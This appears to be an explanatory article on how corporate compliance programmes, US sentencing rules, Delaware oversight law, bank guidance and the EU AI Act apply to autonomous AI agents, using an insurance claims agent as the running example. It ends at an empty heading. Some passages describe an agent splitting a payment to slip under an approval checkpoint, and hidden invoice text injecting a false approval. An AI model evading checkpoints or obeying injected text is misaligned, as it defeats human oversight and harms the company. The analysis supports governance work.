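# Corporate compliance and the deployment of autonomous AI: policies, risk assessment, escalation and the compliance officer's role

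## Compliance functions, AI agents and irreversible harm

Corporate compliance means keeping a company within the law and its own rules. Large companies have a separate staff for this, called the compliance function, usually led by a chief compliance officer. Until recently, that staff dealt almost entirely with the conduct of people, such as a salesperson who pays a bribe or a trader who hides a loss. Companies now also give work to AI agents, which are systems that plan and carry out a task over several steps, using tools such as databases, email or payments. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of millions of interactions published by the AI developer Anthropic, describes agents doing tasks that range from sorting email to cyber espionage. It also found that Anthropic's coding agent was working alone for longer than before.

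An AI agent can also break a company's rules, and can do so many times before anyone checks. The company therefore has to decide what the agent may do, assess the risk before deploying it, and establish who must be told about problems and how quickly. People disagree about how much of this should be the compliance officer's responsibility.

### What a compliance function does

*Compliance functions* (2026), guidance from the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, gives a clear description of the compliance job in banking. The committee brings together bank supervisors from many countries to agree common standards. Compliance staff tell senior management what the law requires and how it is changing. They write the manuals and codes of conduct, train employees and answer their questions. When a bank plans a new product, someone from compliance should sit on the committee that considers it.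 Compliance staff also watch for signs of trouble, such as a jump in customer complaints or an odd pattern of payments, and test whether people are following the rules. If they suspect a breach, they may investigate, with access to any file they need. They report to senior management regularly and, when necessary, straight to the board.

An example shows how compliance differs from related departments. Suppose a claims handler at an insurance company has been paying false claims to a cousin. The legal department advises on the company's liability and on how to recover the money. Risk management estimates what such frauds could cost, as it does for other risks such as storms and falling markets. Security finds out how the handler got around the access controls and fixes the weakness. Compliance asks which rules the handler broke, why training and checks did not catch it, and whom the company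 must tell. Internal audit later examines whether all these departments, including compliance, did their jobs.

In practice, companies do not always keep compliance separate from other functions. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision accepts that some banks place part of compliance inside risk management, though it insists on keeping internal audit separate. Sources disagree about how compliance should relate to the legal department. US health department guidance, quoted by Corporate Compliance Insights, says a compliance officer should neither lead nor report to the legal or financial functions, because other duties might impair the officer's ability to raise risks. *Agency, Authority, and Compliance* (Griffith, 2020) argues the reverse, that an officer accountable only to the firm's interests should decide what the law requires and compliance should then carry out that decision.

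### Where it came from

Much of the modern compliance function grew out of American criminal sentencing. In the 1980s Congress worried that companies were treating fines as a cost of doing business, and it created a commission to write sentencing rules. Grilli, Maass and Ray (2022), in *The Organizational Sentencing Guidelines*, trace how the commission came to favour rewarding companies that police themselves. The commission's rules for organisations took effect in November 1991. In 2004, after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act had ordered a review, the commission put the definition of an effective compliance programme in a separate guideline.

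The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentencing of Organizations* (2025) sets out the points system behind this reward. A convicted company starts with a culpability score of 5. The score rises if, for example, managers took part in the crime or the company obstructed the investigation. It falls by 3 if the company had an effective compliance programme at the time of the offence. With no other adjustments, the programme lowers the score to 2, which reduces the fine range from 1–2 times a base amount to 0.4–0.8 times. On a base of $10 million, the range falls from $10–20 million to $4–8 million. The company loses the credit if it unreasonably delays reporting the offence or, with some exceptions, if senior people were involved.

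To count as effective, a programme needs at least seven things:

- written standards and procedures;
- oversight by the board, with named people in charge who have resources and authority;
- care to keep known wrongdoers out of positions of power;
- training;
- monitoring, periodic evaluation and a way to report concerns without fear of retaliation;
- incentives and discipline;
- a proper response once the company has detected a crime.

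Of the 4,946 organisations that courts sentenced in the first thirty years, Grilli and colleagues count only 11 that earned credit for an effective compliance programme, and 89.6% had no programme at all. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Culpability Factors for Sentenced Organizations* shows one company with an effective programme among the 36 sentenced under the fine rules in fiscal 2025. These figures don't show how well programmes work, because the data cover only convictions and leave out the agreements by which prosecutors defer or drop a case, according to the Commission's *Sentenced Organizations*. Companies with good programmes may commit fewer crimes, or they may settle before their cases reach a judge.

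The pressure on companies to maintain compliance programmes comes largely from prosecutors, who weigh a programme's quality when deciding whether to bring charges. Griffith, in *Corporate governance in an era of compliance*, describes compliance as a structure that government enforcers imposed on firms, rather than one designed by boards, as one would expect. Whatever the merits of Griffith's objections to this arrangement, it implies that companies built their compliance departments with the expectation that officials would review them after something had gone wrong.

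### What an agent can do, and how freely

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's technology regulator, IMDA, describes an agent in terms of its action-space and its autonomy. The action-space is the range of things the agent can do, which depends on its tools and its permissions on those tools. Autonomy is how far the agent decides for itself how to reach a goal, which depends on its instructions and on how closely people are involved.

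An AI agent that handles insurance claims might receive one for a flooded kitchen. It reads the form and photographs, looks up the policy, compares the repair estimate with similar ones, decides whether to pay, sends the money and writes to the customer. If the agent can only read files and draft a recommendation, its action-space is small. Permission to change customer records, pay up to $5,000 and email outsiders makes the action-space much larger, even if the underlying model is the same.

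An agent's autonomy can change while its tools stay the same. The insurer might give the agent a fixed procedure and have a clerk approve each payment. It might require approval only for payments above a certain sum. A point where the agent must wait for a person's consent is called an approval checkpoint. Or the insurer might tell the agent to settle claims fairly, then review a sample itself afterwards. In IMDA's scheme, the scope of an agent's actions mainly affects how bad a failure would be, and its autonomy mainly affects how likely a failure is.

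An agent's job title can be a poor guide to what it can do. Some agents operate an ordinary computer and browser, clicking and typing as an employee would. A "claims agent" of this kind can access anything its login allows, which may include much that is unrelated to claims.

### Three routes to the same wrong payment

Suppose the claims agent pays $9,000 for a kitchen that the policy did not cover. The cause could be misuse, meaning that a person wanted the wrong payment and used the system to get it. The claimant might hide white text in the repair invoice stating that a manager has approved the claim, and the agent might act on it. Or a manager might enter a false approval for a friend.

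In another version everyone is honest. The insurer has told the agent to close claims quickly, and the agent pays doubtful ones because paying closes a file faster than asking questions. It might also split the $9,000 into two payments to stay under a $5,000 checkpoint. This is misalignment, which means that the agent pursues something its operators did not intend, or pursues their goal by means they would reject.

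The agent might instead mistake an expired clause in the policy for a current one. This is an error, because the agent was doing what the insurer wanted, in an acceptable way, but had a fact wrong. A rough test for telling error from misalignment is to imagine giving the agent the correct fact. A mistaken agent would then correct its decision, but the misaligned agent, which had already read the policy correctly, would still pay the claim.

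Misuse, misalignment and error may produce the same entry in the accounts, but they need largely different remedies. Misuse calls for tighter access and a fraud investigation, misalignment for a different goal and limits that the agent cannot get round, and error for better testing and better data. The categories overlap. An agent that misunderstands an instruction could count as either misalignment or error, and an attacker may exploit an existing error.

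Compliance departments are familiar with misuse, where there is a person to blame. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024), a guide for prosecutors, includes questions about misuse of AI by insiders and, separately, about its unintended consequences. The older sentencing rules fit the unintended cases less well. The U.S. Sentencing Commission defines a compliance programme as one "designed to prevent and detect criminal conduct", and an "agent" as an individual with authority to act for the organisation, such as a director, an employee or a contractor. When an AI agent misreads a clause, there is no crime and nobody to discipline, except perhaps the people who deployed the software.

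### Why speed and copying matter

A simple calculation gives the number of wrong actions that a company should expect before it reacts:

wrong actions before detection = actions per hour × share wrong × hours until someone stops them

In a hypothetical case, an insurer's AI agent performs 2,000 actions an hour, gets 0.5% of them wrong and runs for 8 hours before anyone notices. It makes 2,000 × 0.005 × 8 = 80 wrong actions. A clerk with the same error rate who performs 20 actions an hour makes 0.8 over the same period. To match the clerk's figure, the insurer would have to cut the agent's error rate to 0.005% or catch the problem in just under five minutes. If the fault begins at 6 p.m. on Friday and nobody looks until 8 a.m. on Monday, the agent makes 620 wrong actions.

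Whether an agent is worse than the office it replaced depends on how its mistakes are spread as well as how many it makes. A hundred clerks handling the same 2,000 actions an hour at the same error rate would also make 80 mistakes a day, but they would go wrong in different ways. One might misread dates and another might be careless after lunch, and colleagues would notice some of the mistakes. If the mistakes are independent, a day's total will nearly always fall between 60 and 100.

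Copies of one model share the same flaws, so their errors may not average out. In an extreme case, the agent makes no mistakes on 199 days out of 200, and on the remaining day a bad update makes all 16,000 of its actions wrong. The average is still 80 errors a day, but the insurer gets them all at once after a long run of perfect days. Real systems presumably fall between this extreme and evenly spread errors, with one type of claim going wrong every time and the rest handled well. A second copy of the same model is therefore a weak check on the first, and a good record over several months is weaker evidence about the next day than it would be for a room full of clerks.

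The formula also counts each action once, although one mistake can cause others. In IMDA's example, an invented inventory figure leads later steps in a supply chain to order far too much or too little. IMDA also warns that agents' speed makes it hard for overseers to catch an unauthorised action before it does harm, and that people who must constantly approve actions grow tired of alerts and start to trust the machine.

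The last term, "hours until someone stops them", includes the time it takes for someone to notice the problem and escalate it to a person with the authority to act, and for that person to decide and switch the agent off.

### Degrees of irreversible harm

Eighty wrong actions may be a nuisance or a catastrophe, depending on whether anyone can undo them. Irreversible harm is damage that nobody can undo at any reasonable cost. It comes in degrees. IMDA contrasts an agent that schedules meetings, which can easily reschedule them, with one that sends emails to outsiders, and it adds that a change is harder to reverse once it has led to a contract or a sale. For an insurer the scale might look like this:

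| What the agent did | What anyone can do afterwards |
|---|---|
| Booked an inspection for the wrong day | Move it |
| Emailed a customer a wrong answer | Send a correction; the first email remains |
| Paid a stranger, or agreed a settlement | Try to recover the money, perhaps through lawyers and without success |
| Deleted records that had no backup, or leaked medical files | Compensate people; the data stay lost, or stay public |
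| Wrongly refused urgent treatment, and the patient died | Nothing for the patient |

An action's row in the table depends on the circumstances. An email with somebody else's medical file attached belongs with the leaks. Actions can also move down the table as time passes. A bank may be able to recall a payment in the first hours but not the next week, and deleted records are recoverable only while a backup exists. Scale also affects whether an error can be reversed. An insurer can correct one mistaken refusal letter, but if it sends several thousand, some recipients will already have abandoned the repair or borrowed money to pay for it by the time the insurer corrects them.

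A function that exists to detect and correct past misconduct suits the cases at the top of this table much better than those at the bottom. It tests periodically and reviews risk at least once a year, and the sentencing rules allow a company reasonable time to investigate before it reports. Once the company has found an offence, it compensates the victims, disciplines those responsible and amends the programme, which is a decent remedy for an overcharged customer. The U.S. Sentencing Commission also states that failing to prevent one offence does not necessarily make a programme ineffective. That standard is fair to companies with thousands of fallible employees, but it helps little when a single failure destroys the only copy of something.

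Compliance staff also work to prevent misconduct. They assess risks in advance and can object to a new product. But between that early review and a later investigation, much of the prevention comes from employees' training, conscience and fear of dismissal. An AI agent may or may not follow a written policy, but the threat of dismissal does not restrain it. Preventing harm then depends on controls in the software and its permissions, or on a person who intervenes within minutes.

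### Four views and three questions

One school of thought would extend a company's existing compliance programme, including its rules, training, reporting line and investigators, to cover AI agents. A second would set each agent's freedom by the worst harm it could do, sort uses into risk tiers, and rely on technical limits, which software enforces whatever the agent attempts. A third thinks companies will relax rules and tiers when a profitable launch is at stake, and would give an independent officer the power to stop a deployment without the consent of the team that runs it. A fourth holds that companies using AI cannot contain these risks alone, and that the main burden should fall on the developers who train the models, on the state and on insurers.

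A company could combine several of these, and many will. Where to put most of the weight depends on three questions of fact.

If AI agents follow company rules about as reliably as trained staff, a company can do much to control them by extending its existing compliance programme. Otherwise, a written policy offers very little protection, and the company has to rely on technical limits.

Approval checkpoints, escalation and an officer with the power to stop a deployment all depend on someone being able to understand what is happening and act before the damage is done. Where nobody can, the company has to limit what the agent can access or change before launch.

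Compliance functions may not have the power and knowledge that the role needs. An officer who learns of a deployment after launch, or who cannot tell a risky permission from a harmless one, will prevent little harm, whatever their formal duties. If most officers are in that position, there is a stronger case for outside control over leaving the task to the company.

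## What the law and regulators ask of companies that use AI

Companies that use AI face both binding law and guidance. A court or regulator can enforce binding law, and a company that breaks it may have to pay fines or damages. Guidance describes how officials expect to judge a company, or what they regard as good practice, and ignoring it is not in itself an offence. Much of the binding law is older than AI agents and covers them only because it covers everything a company does. Most documents that discuss agents by name, including Singapore's framework, are guidance.

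A compliance officer who objects to a launch needs to know whether it would break the law or whether an examiner may just ask about it later. The first is a much stronger objection, though sometimes the officer has only the second.

### What US prosecutors ask

Prosecutors using the U.S. Department of Justice guide start by asking whether a company's compliance programme is well designed, whether the company applies it in good faith and with enough resources and authority, and whether it works in practice. They assess the programme both as it was at the time of the offence and as it is when they decide on charges, so a company can improve its position by fixing problems in between. Their assessment affects the form of any prosecution or settlement, the size of the penalty and whether the company must accept an outside monitor.

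The department added its questions about AI in September 2024. Six months earlier, according to the speech reprinted in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *DOJ Announces Revisions to Corporate Compliance Guidance*, the deputy attorney general had announced that prosecutors would consider how companies reduce the risk of misusing AI. For the insurer with the claims agent, the main questions come to roughly this:

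- What prevents insiders from misusing the agent, deliberately or recklessly, as when a manager enters a false approval for a friend?
- How does the insurer limit consequences that nobody intended, such as split payments that stay under a checkpoint?
- Which controls keep the agent to its intended purpose?
- What baseline of human decision-making does the insurer use to assess the agent?
- How does the insurer monitor and enforce accountability for the agent's use?

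The question about a baseline may be the hardest to answer, because the insurer would need to know how often its own clerks pay the wrong claim, and many companies have presumably never measured this. The guide also does not specify how the agent should compare with the baseline, including whether matching the clerks on average is enough.

Prosecutors also ask what training a company has given its "gatekeepers", the people with authority to approve things, and whether they know what misconduct to look for and when to escalate. The department had human misconduct in mind, but the questions apply equally well to a clerk who approves an AI agent's payments.

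The September 2024 version was still in use in spring 2026, according to an article on the legal site Mondaq, but the policy around it has changed. Manatt's *DOJ’s First‑Ever Corporate Enforcement Policy* describes rules from March 2026 that cover all corporate criminal cases except antitrust. Under these rules, the department will decline to prosecute a company that voluntarily discloses misconduct, cooperates and puts things right, unless certain aggravating circumstances apply. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, the department still expects an effective, risk-based compliance programme and an analysis of what caused the misconduct. A company that uses AI agents therefore has more reason to keep good logs and detect problems early, because it can only disclose misconduct it has noticed.

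All of this applies only when there may have been a crime. Prosecutors may read the insurer's risk assessment after someone misuses the agent, but they almost certainly won't after an honest error.

### The duty of oversight in Delaware

Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, so Delaware's courts largely decide what their directors owe shareholders. The law on directors' oversight is binding, but it requires less than its reputation might suggest. It began with *Caremark* (1996), a case about a healthcare company that had faced charges over paying doctors to refer patients. The court reasoned that directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system that brings legal problems to their attention.

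Delaware's Supreme Court adopted this view in 2006, in *Stone v. Ritter*, and described two ways directors can breach the duty. They can utterly fail to set up any system of reporting or controls, or they can have a system and consciously fail to monitor it, for instance by ignoring its warnings. In both cases the plaintiff must prove bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they were not doing their job. Carelessness or a bad outcome is not enough. The plaintiff is usually a shareholder suing on the company's behalf, who must normally also show that the board could not have fairly decided for itself whether to sue, and most such claims fail early.

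*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) is a well-known exception. Three people died after Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, sold products contaminated with listeria. According to the complaint, the board had no food safety committee and no regular process for hearing about food safety, although the company made little besides ice cream. Blue Bell argued that its managers followed food regulations and briefed the board on operations. The Delaware Supreme Court let the case proceed because this didn't show that the board itself had tried to oversee food safety, the company's most important risk.

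In 2023 a Delaware court held in the *McDonald's* case that corporate officers, like directors, owe a duty of oversight. Shareholders had accused the company's former head of human resources of ignoring signs of widespread sexual harassment. The court later dismissed the claims against the directors, who had responded when they learned of the problem. An officer's duty generally covers their own area and includes passing serious warnings upwards. A chief compliance officer's area is presumably the company's obedience to the law as a whole, so the decision may expose them to liability more than most of their colleagues. They would still be liable only if they had acted in bad faith.

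Paying claims is central to an insurer's business. If an agent handled most of an insurer's claims and unlawfully refused thousands, and the board never received any report on it, a shareholder could fairly compare the case to Blue Bell. The comparison is weaker if the agent merely loses money. In 2022 a Delaware court dismissed a claim over the hacking of the software company SolarWinds, partly because the plaintiffs could not point to a law the company had broken. Delaware judges have been reluctant to apply the duty of oversight to ordinary business risk. They also ask whether the board tried to have an oversight system, and they usually accept a mediocre one.

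### Supervisors of banks and brokers

Financial supervisors can examine a company before anything goes wrong. In the US, though, most of what they have written about AI agents is guidance, and the most formal document does not cover agents.

On 17 April 2026, the three federal bank regulators replaced SR 11-7, the guidance on model risk that American banks had used for fifteen years. Model risk is the risk that a bank relies on a faulty model or uses a sound one for the wrong purpose. The replacement, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, also replaced a 2021 statement on models used to combat money laundering. The regulators expect the new guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

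The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, published the same guidance with its own bulletin. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) defines a model as a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into estimates. A formula that estimates a borrower's chance of default would be one example. The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because the regulators consider them new and fast-changing. According to the bulletin, non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism". Banks therefore had detailed but optional guidance for their default formulas and nothing comparable for AI agents that could move customers' money, though they still had to obey consumer law and operate safely.

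In April the regulators also promised a request for information on banks' use of AI, including agents, "in the near future". In June The Financial Express still described it as planned, and it seems not to have appeared since. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, one of the three regulators, has separately asked for comments on how it examines banks' technology. FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow* reports that this request mentions agents.

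The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November 2026 with a framework for its examiners, which refers to AI as "Super Intelligence", following an October executive order. Its main principle is that a bank's controls "could increase" with the consequences of an agent's failure or misuse (OCC, 2026). Technical sophistication matters less, so a simple agent that follows fixed rules but can initiate transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

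Some details of the OCC's AI framework are more demanding than its cautious wording suggests. According to Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026), a bank may define an agent's purpose in testable terms, and examiners may treat anything the agent does outside that purpose as a control failure, even if the result looks reasonable. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) lists controls that the OCC mentions for agents, including narrow permissions, rate limits, kill switches and tested fallback procedures. Reviewers may need the expertise, time and authority to halt an action, and the OCC warns that a high volume of approvals can undermine their oversight.

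The OCC's framework is not binding. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) says that it creates no new expectations and that the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. Banks still have reason to read it, because it shows what examiners may ask. Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026) reports that the umbrella group for state examiners, whose agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, published its own questions and risk tiers in September. Federal regulators are already asking banks how they limit agents, audit the agents' decisions and shut them down, according to sources quoted in Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026). Those sources say that the regulators are gathering information and not yet telling banks what to do.

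For brokerage firms, the guidance rests on a binding rule. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates brokers under government supervision, requires each firm to have a supervisory system reasonably designed to achieve compliance. In 2024 FINRA reminded firms that its rules apply to generative AI as to any other technology. Its oversight report for 2026 discusses agents that act without human approval, exceed their authority or make decisions that are hard to trace. It suggests that firms consider how to monitor an agent's access, how to record and restrict its actions, and where to keep a person involved. A firm doesn't have to adopt any particular suggestion, but FINRA can discipline it if its supervision as a whole is unreasonable. FINRA doesn't need to show bad faith, as a shareholder suing in Delaware would.

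### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to a binding list of duties for deployers. Most of these duties apply only to "high-risk" systems, which the Act defines largely by what they are used for. Examples include systems that select job applicants, assess creditworthiness, or assess risk and set prices for life and health insurance.

Before using a high-risk system, a deployer must assign its oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Some deployers must also assess the system's effect on fundamental rights. These are mainly public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for the kinds of insurance just mentioned. The assessment covers who might be affected, what harm they could suffer, how people will oversee the system and what the deployer will do if harm occurs.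 The deployer must send the results to the authorities.

Once the system is running, the deployer must follow the developer's instructions, monitor the system and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. It must tell people when it uses the system to make, or help make, decisions about them. If it has reason to think that the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the developer and the authorities without undue delay. It must report a serious incident immediately. Fines for breaking these duties can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

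Of the rules discussed here, the duty to suspend most directly requires a company to stop using an AI system, and it applies before anyone has proved harm. But the deployer must first have reason to suspect a risk, which depends on how well it has monitored the system. The Act also doesn't specify how quickly someone must be able to switch the system off, or require that person to be independent of the team that runs it.

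These duties were due to start in August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed above and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Until December 2027 a company can deploy an agent for hiring or credit without meeting them, though the Act's bans and the EU's data protection law already apply.

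### Data protection in the UK and automated decisions in Colorado

Data protection law applies to nearly every agent that handles information about people. In October 2026 the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, warned that agents' autonomy is "not an excuse for poor compliance". It was also making enquiries with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute after reports that agents under test had bypassed protections and accessed outside systems. The ICO had said in an earlier report that agents are not legal entities, and that an organisation remains responsible for how it uses personal data even if it blames the agent.

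The underlying law is binding, and some of its requirements apply before launch. A company must carry out an impact assessment before it uses personal data in a way likely to create a high risk for people. It must keep the data secure, which can include being able to restore them after an incident. When a company makes a significant decision about someone without meaningful human involvement, that person can generally contest it and have a human review it. The company usually has 72 hours to report a data breach after becoming aware of it, and accidental destruction of personal data counts as a breach.

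Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026) describes the ICO's views on how this law applies to agents. The ICO expects companies to choose an agent's level of autonomy deliberately and to set permissions and approval thresholds in proportion to the risk. It suggests registering each agent to an owner, with a set purpose and set capabilities. It would also judge human involvement across the whole workflow, so a clerk's approval of one step in a long chain of machine decisions may not count as meaningful involvement. These expectations could change, and the ICO plans to publish guidance in spring 2027, according to Malcolm's *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers* (2026).

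Colorado, by contrast, has cut back its requirements. In 2024 it became the first American state to pass a comprehensive AI law. That law would have required deployers of high-risk AI to run risk-management programmes (Constangy, *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law*). The governor signed a replacement on 14 May 2026, a few weeks before the original was due to start, so the 2024 law will never take effect (Morrison Foerster, 2026). The replacement drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination (DLA Piper, *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation*, 2026).

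Colorado has largely replaced companies' duty to manage AI risk in advance with a duty to explain decisions and reconsider some of them. The new law applies when automated tools "materially influence" important decisions about consumers. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by the AI developer xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). Companies will have to notify people beforehand and explain an adverse outcome within 30 days, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, according to Bright Defense's *Colorado Rewrites Major AI Law Ahead of January 2027 Rollout* (2026). People will be able to correct wrong data and, in some cases, have a human reconsider the decision. The privacy group EPIC objects that many of the industries likely to use such tools are exempt, and that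 only the attorney general can enforce the law.

### The claims agent under these rules

Suppose the insurer is a Delaware company that sells home insurance in Colorado, France and the UK. The bank guidance and FINRA's rules don't apply to it. More surprisingly, the EU's high-risk duties probably won't either, even after December 2027, because the insurance entry in the Act covers life and health policies, and covers pricing and risk assessment rather than the payment of claims. The main rules that remain are these:

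| Stage | Binding law | Guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Before launch | UK and French data protection: impact assessment if the risk is high, security, a lawful basis for using the data. Delaware: some system for telling the board about serious legal problems | Justice Department questions on risk assessment, purpose and baseline; ICO views on owners and permissions |
| While the agent runs | Customers' rights over significant automated decisions in the UK and France; state insurance law on fair claims handling; perhaps notices in Colorado from 2027 | ICO views on logs and human review |
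| After harm | Data breach reports in the UK and France; directors and officers must not ignore warnings; perhaps explanations and human review in Colorado | Justice Department policy on disclosure and repair |

The Colorado entries are uncertain. Particle.news' *Colorado Narrows AI Law and Shifts Oversight to Decision-Level Disclosure* lists insurance among the areas the new law covers, but the insurer would have to check the exemptions and consult its American insurance regulators. Under a 2023 bulletin that many states have adopted, insurers are expected to keep a written programme for their use of AI. State laws also commonly forbid insurers to refuse a claim without a reasonable investigation.

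These rules protect customers from bad decisions much better than they protect anyone from an agent with too much access. If the agent wrongly refuses to pay for the kitchen, the customer can complain under insurance law and perhaps demand a human review. If it wrongly pays $9,000, the insurer bears the loss, and usually nobody outside the company has a reason to intervene. The same applies if it deletes the only copy of the insurer's pricing software, which contains no personal data. In the UK and France, the law on securing personal data would at least push the insurer to keep backups of customer files and limit the agent's access to them.

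The rules also leave a gap in timing. If the agent starts leaking British customers' files at 6 p.m. on a Friday, the 72 hours begin when the insurer becomes aware of the leak, which may be on Monday morning. None of the binding rules in the table expressly requires the insurer to have somebody available over the weekend who can recognise the problem and switch the agent off. A regulator might conclude afterwards that the insurer's security was inadequate without such a person, but the insurer has to decide for itself before launch whether it needs one.

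## The case for extending existing compliance programmes to AI agents

Companies already let people do things that could cause great damage. A treasurer can send millions to the wrong account, a database administrator can delete every customer file, and an outside payroll firm holds the bank details of the whole staff. Large companies manage these risks with the controls listed in ODSC's *Does Your AI Need a Boss?*: defined responsibilities, limits on access to confidential material, layers of supervision, required approvals, monitoring, training and mandatory escalation. Those who would extend compliance programmes to AI agents think these controls cover most of what a company needs.

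The best argument for extending existing programmes is that an agent can break many laws that have nothing to do with AI. Suppose an AI purchasing agent orders valves from a company under sanctions. The sanctions officer knows which lists to check and how to handle a breach, but may not know the agent exists. A separate AI committee would know about the agent but might not think to check for sanctions. Galvin (2026), a former compliance counsel at the Justice Department, describes similar problems in antitrust, export control and employment law in *Meet Your New Colleague. It’s Already Making Decisions*. Galvin calls it "a predictable path to failure" to handle the new AI laws in a silo while the people responsible for other risks discover agents on their own.

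A compliance department also has investigators, a hotline and a reporting line to the board, which a new AI office would have to build. Understanding AI's *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard* argues that many techniques for supervising people will work on agents and that some will work better. For example, an insurer can test an agent on a thousand invented claims before deploying it, which is more testing than any job applicant would accept.

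In a 2025 panel of experts for MIT Sloan Management Review's *Agentic AI at Scale*, 69% thought that holding agents accountable requires new management approaches and 25% did not. But the two sides may be closer than the vote suggests. One panellist who wanted new approaches, Jai Ganesh of Harman International, would have companies define each agent's role, the decisions it may make and when it must escalate. A bank that has written down who may approve which loans already does much the same for its staff. The main difference is that companies have to spell out for an agent much of what they leave to a human worker's judgement.

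### The agent as an employee

Chandrasekhar, Gesser and colleagues, lawyers at Debevoise & Plimpton, would adapt companies' staff controls for AI agents. They distinguish between what an agent can access and what it has authority to do. A claims handler's login may open every file in the company, but the handler has authority to read only their own cases, and most handlers respect that limit. The lawyers would not rely on written instructions alone to keep an agent within its authority. They would add permissions, approval gates, monitoring and logs.

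They would also periodically test agents that have significant authority, under realistic and hostile conditions. The insurer might send its agent a $6,000 claim when the agent's limit is $5,000, or a message from somebody pretending to be a director. If an agent exceeds its authority, the company can restrict its permissions, reconfigure or retrain it, suspend it, or decommission it, much as it would warn, retrain, suspend or dismiss an employee.

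The analogy with employees is weakest on discipline, because an agent has "no career to protect", as GRC Report's *The “AI Employee” Is a Governance Failure Waiting to Happen* puts it. Corrective measures therefore work only by fixing the fault, and the insurer has to fix it in every agent that shares it. Agents also lack the tacit knowledge of human employees, according to FINRA's *Emerging Trend in GenAI*. Unlike a clerk, an agent may need to be told that a customer who submits the same claim twice has had only one flood.

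In June 2026 the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, published draft guidance titled *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026). The draft suggested that financial firms adapt their human resources controls to treat agents as "synthetic employees". The FSB dropped this suggestion from the final version, published in October. According to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*, the FSB now tells firms to recognise that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways.

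Calling an agent an employee may also affect how carefully people check its work. In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave managers in finance and human resources 20 minutes to review up to five documents containing errors. They told some managers that an AI tool wrote the drafts, others that the author was "ALEX-3", an AI employee on the department's organisation chart, and the rest that it was a human called Alex. Across all 813 managers, the labels made no statistically significant difference. But among managers whose companies already list agents on such charts, those who reviewed ALEX-3's drafts scored about 0.37 out of 1 for accuracy, against 0.44 for those who reviewed the AI tool's. They were also 22 percentage points more likely to ask for another review, and they assigned 9 points less of the responsibility to themselves.

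*Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (Kropp, Bedard and colleagues, 2026) reports an 18% drop in the number of errors found. The drop appeared only among managers at companies with agents on their organisation charts, though GRC Report repeats the figure as if it applied to everyone in the study. These managers were about 23% of those originally surveyed, which suggests that only about 60 of them saw each label. The result is a reason to be wary of giving software a name and a job title, but it is a weak argument against permissions, supervision and testing, which the experiment did not examine.

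### The agent as a supplier's product

The GRC Report article, by a specialist in compliance and supplier risk, proposes treating an agent as software, and as third-party software if it relies on a vendor's model or cloud. The company would carry out due diligence on the supplier and its product before buying, negotiate a contract covering data, liability and service levels, and monitor the supplier throughout the relationship. The agent would have its own login, with only the permissions its task requires. Changes to it would need the same approval as changes to other important software, and a named person would be accountable for what it does.

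Extending existing compliance programmes to AI agents makes it harder for a company to blame the software. If an agent pays a false claim, the company has to ask who selected the agent, who configured it and who gave it access to the payment system.

Due diligence on the supplier works less well for an agent, because the agent chooses its own steps. Payroll software does much the same thing every month, so a buyer who has examined it knows roughly what to expect. Two insurers could buy the same claims agent, give it different instructions and get different behaviour, and a strangely worded letter from a claimant could change that behaviour again. Developers' documentation for their models may not help much because, as the FSB notes, it may give no guidance on integrating a model safely into a particular firm. If an insurer builds its own agent on a bought model, due diligence on the supplier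 covers even less of what could go wrong.

### Where the two versions conflict

Suppose again that the claims agent wrongly pays $9,000 for a kitchen. The insurer needs to know how much authority the agent had and who was supervising it, as it would if an employee had made the mistake. It also needs to know who configured the agent, whether the vendor had changed the model and whether the contract allows the insurer to recover the money, as it would if a product had failed.

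The main disagreement is over whether an agent can earn more freedom through a good record. Kate Jones, who heads a forum of British digital regulators, compared agents to new staff in a speech reported in Mondaq's *Keeping AI Agents From Going Rogue*. In her comparison, an agent starts as an apprentice whose work people check in full, becomes a colleague, and increasingly resembles an employee working independently within a set remit. If the agent is treated as a product, a good record does not entitle it to wider access, and someone must assess any such change afresh. Treating it as a product is safer, because a model update could suddenly make its record obsolete.

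A company can combine the two fairly easily by supervising and testing the agent much as it would a new employee, while keeping it in the software register and holding a person responsible for it.

### What a deployment policy contains

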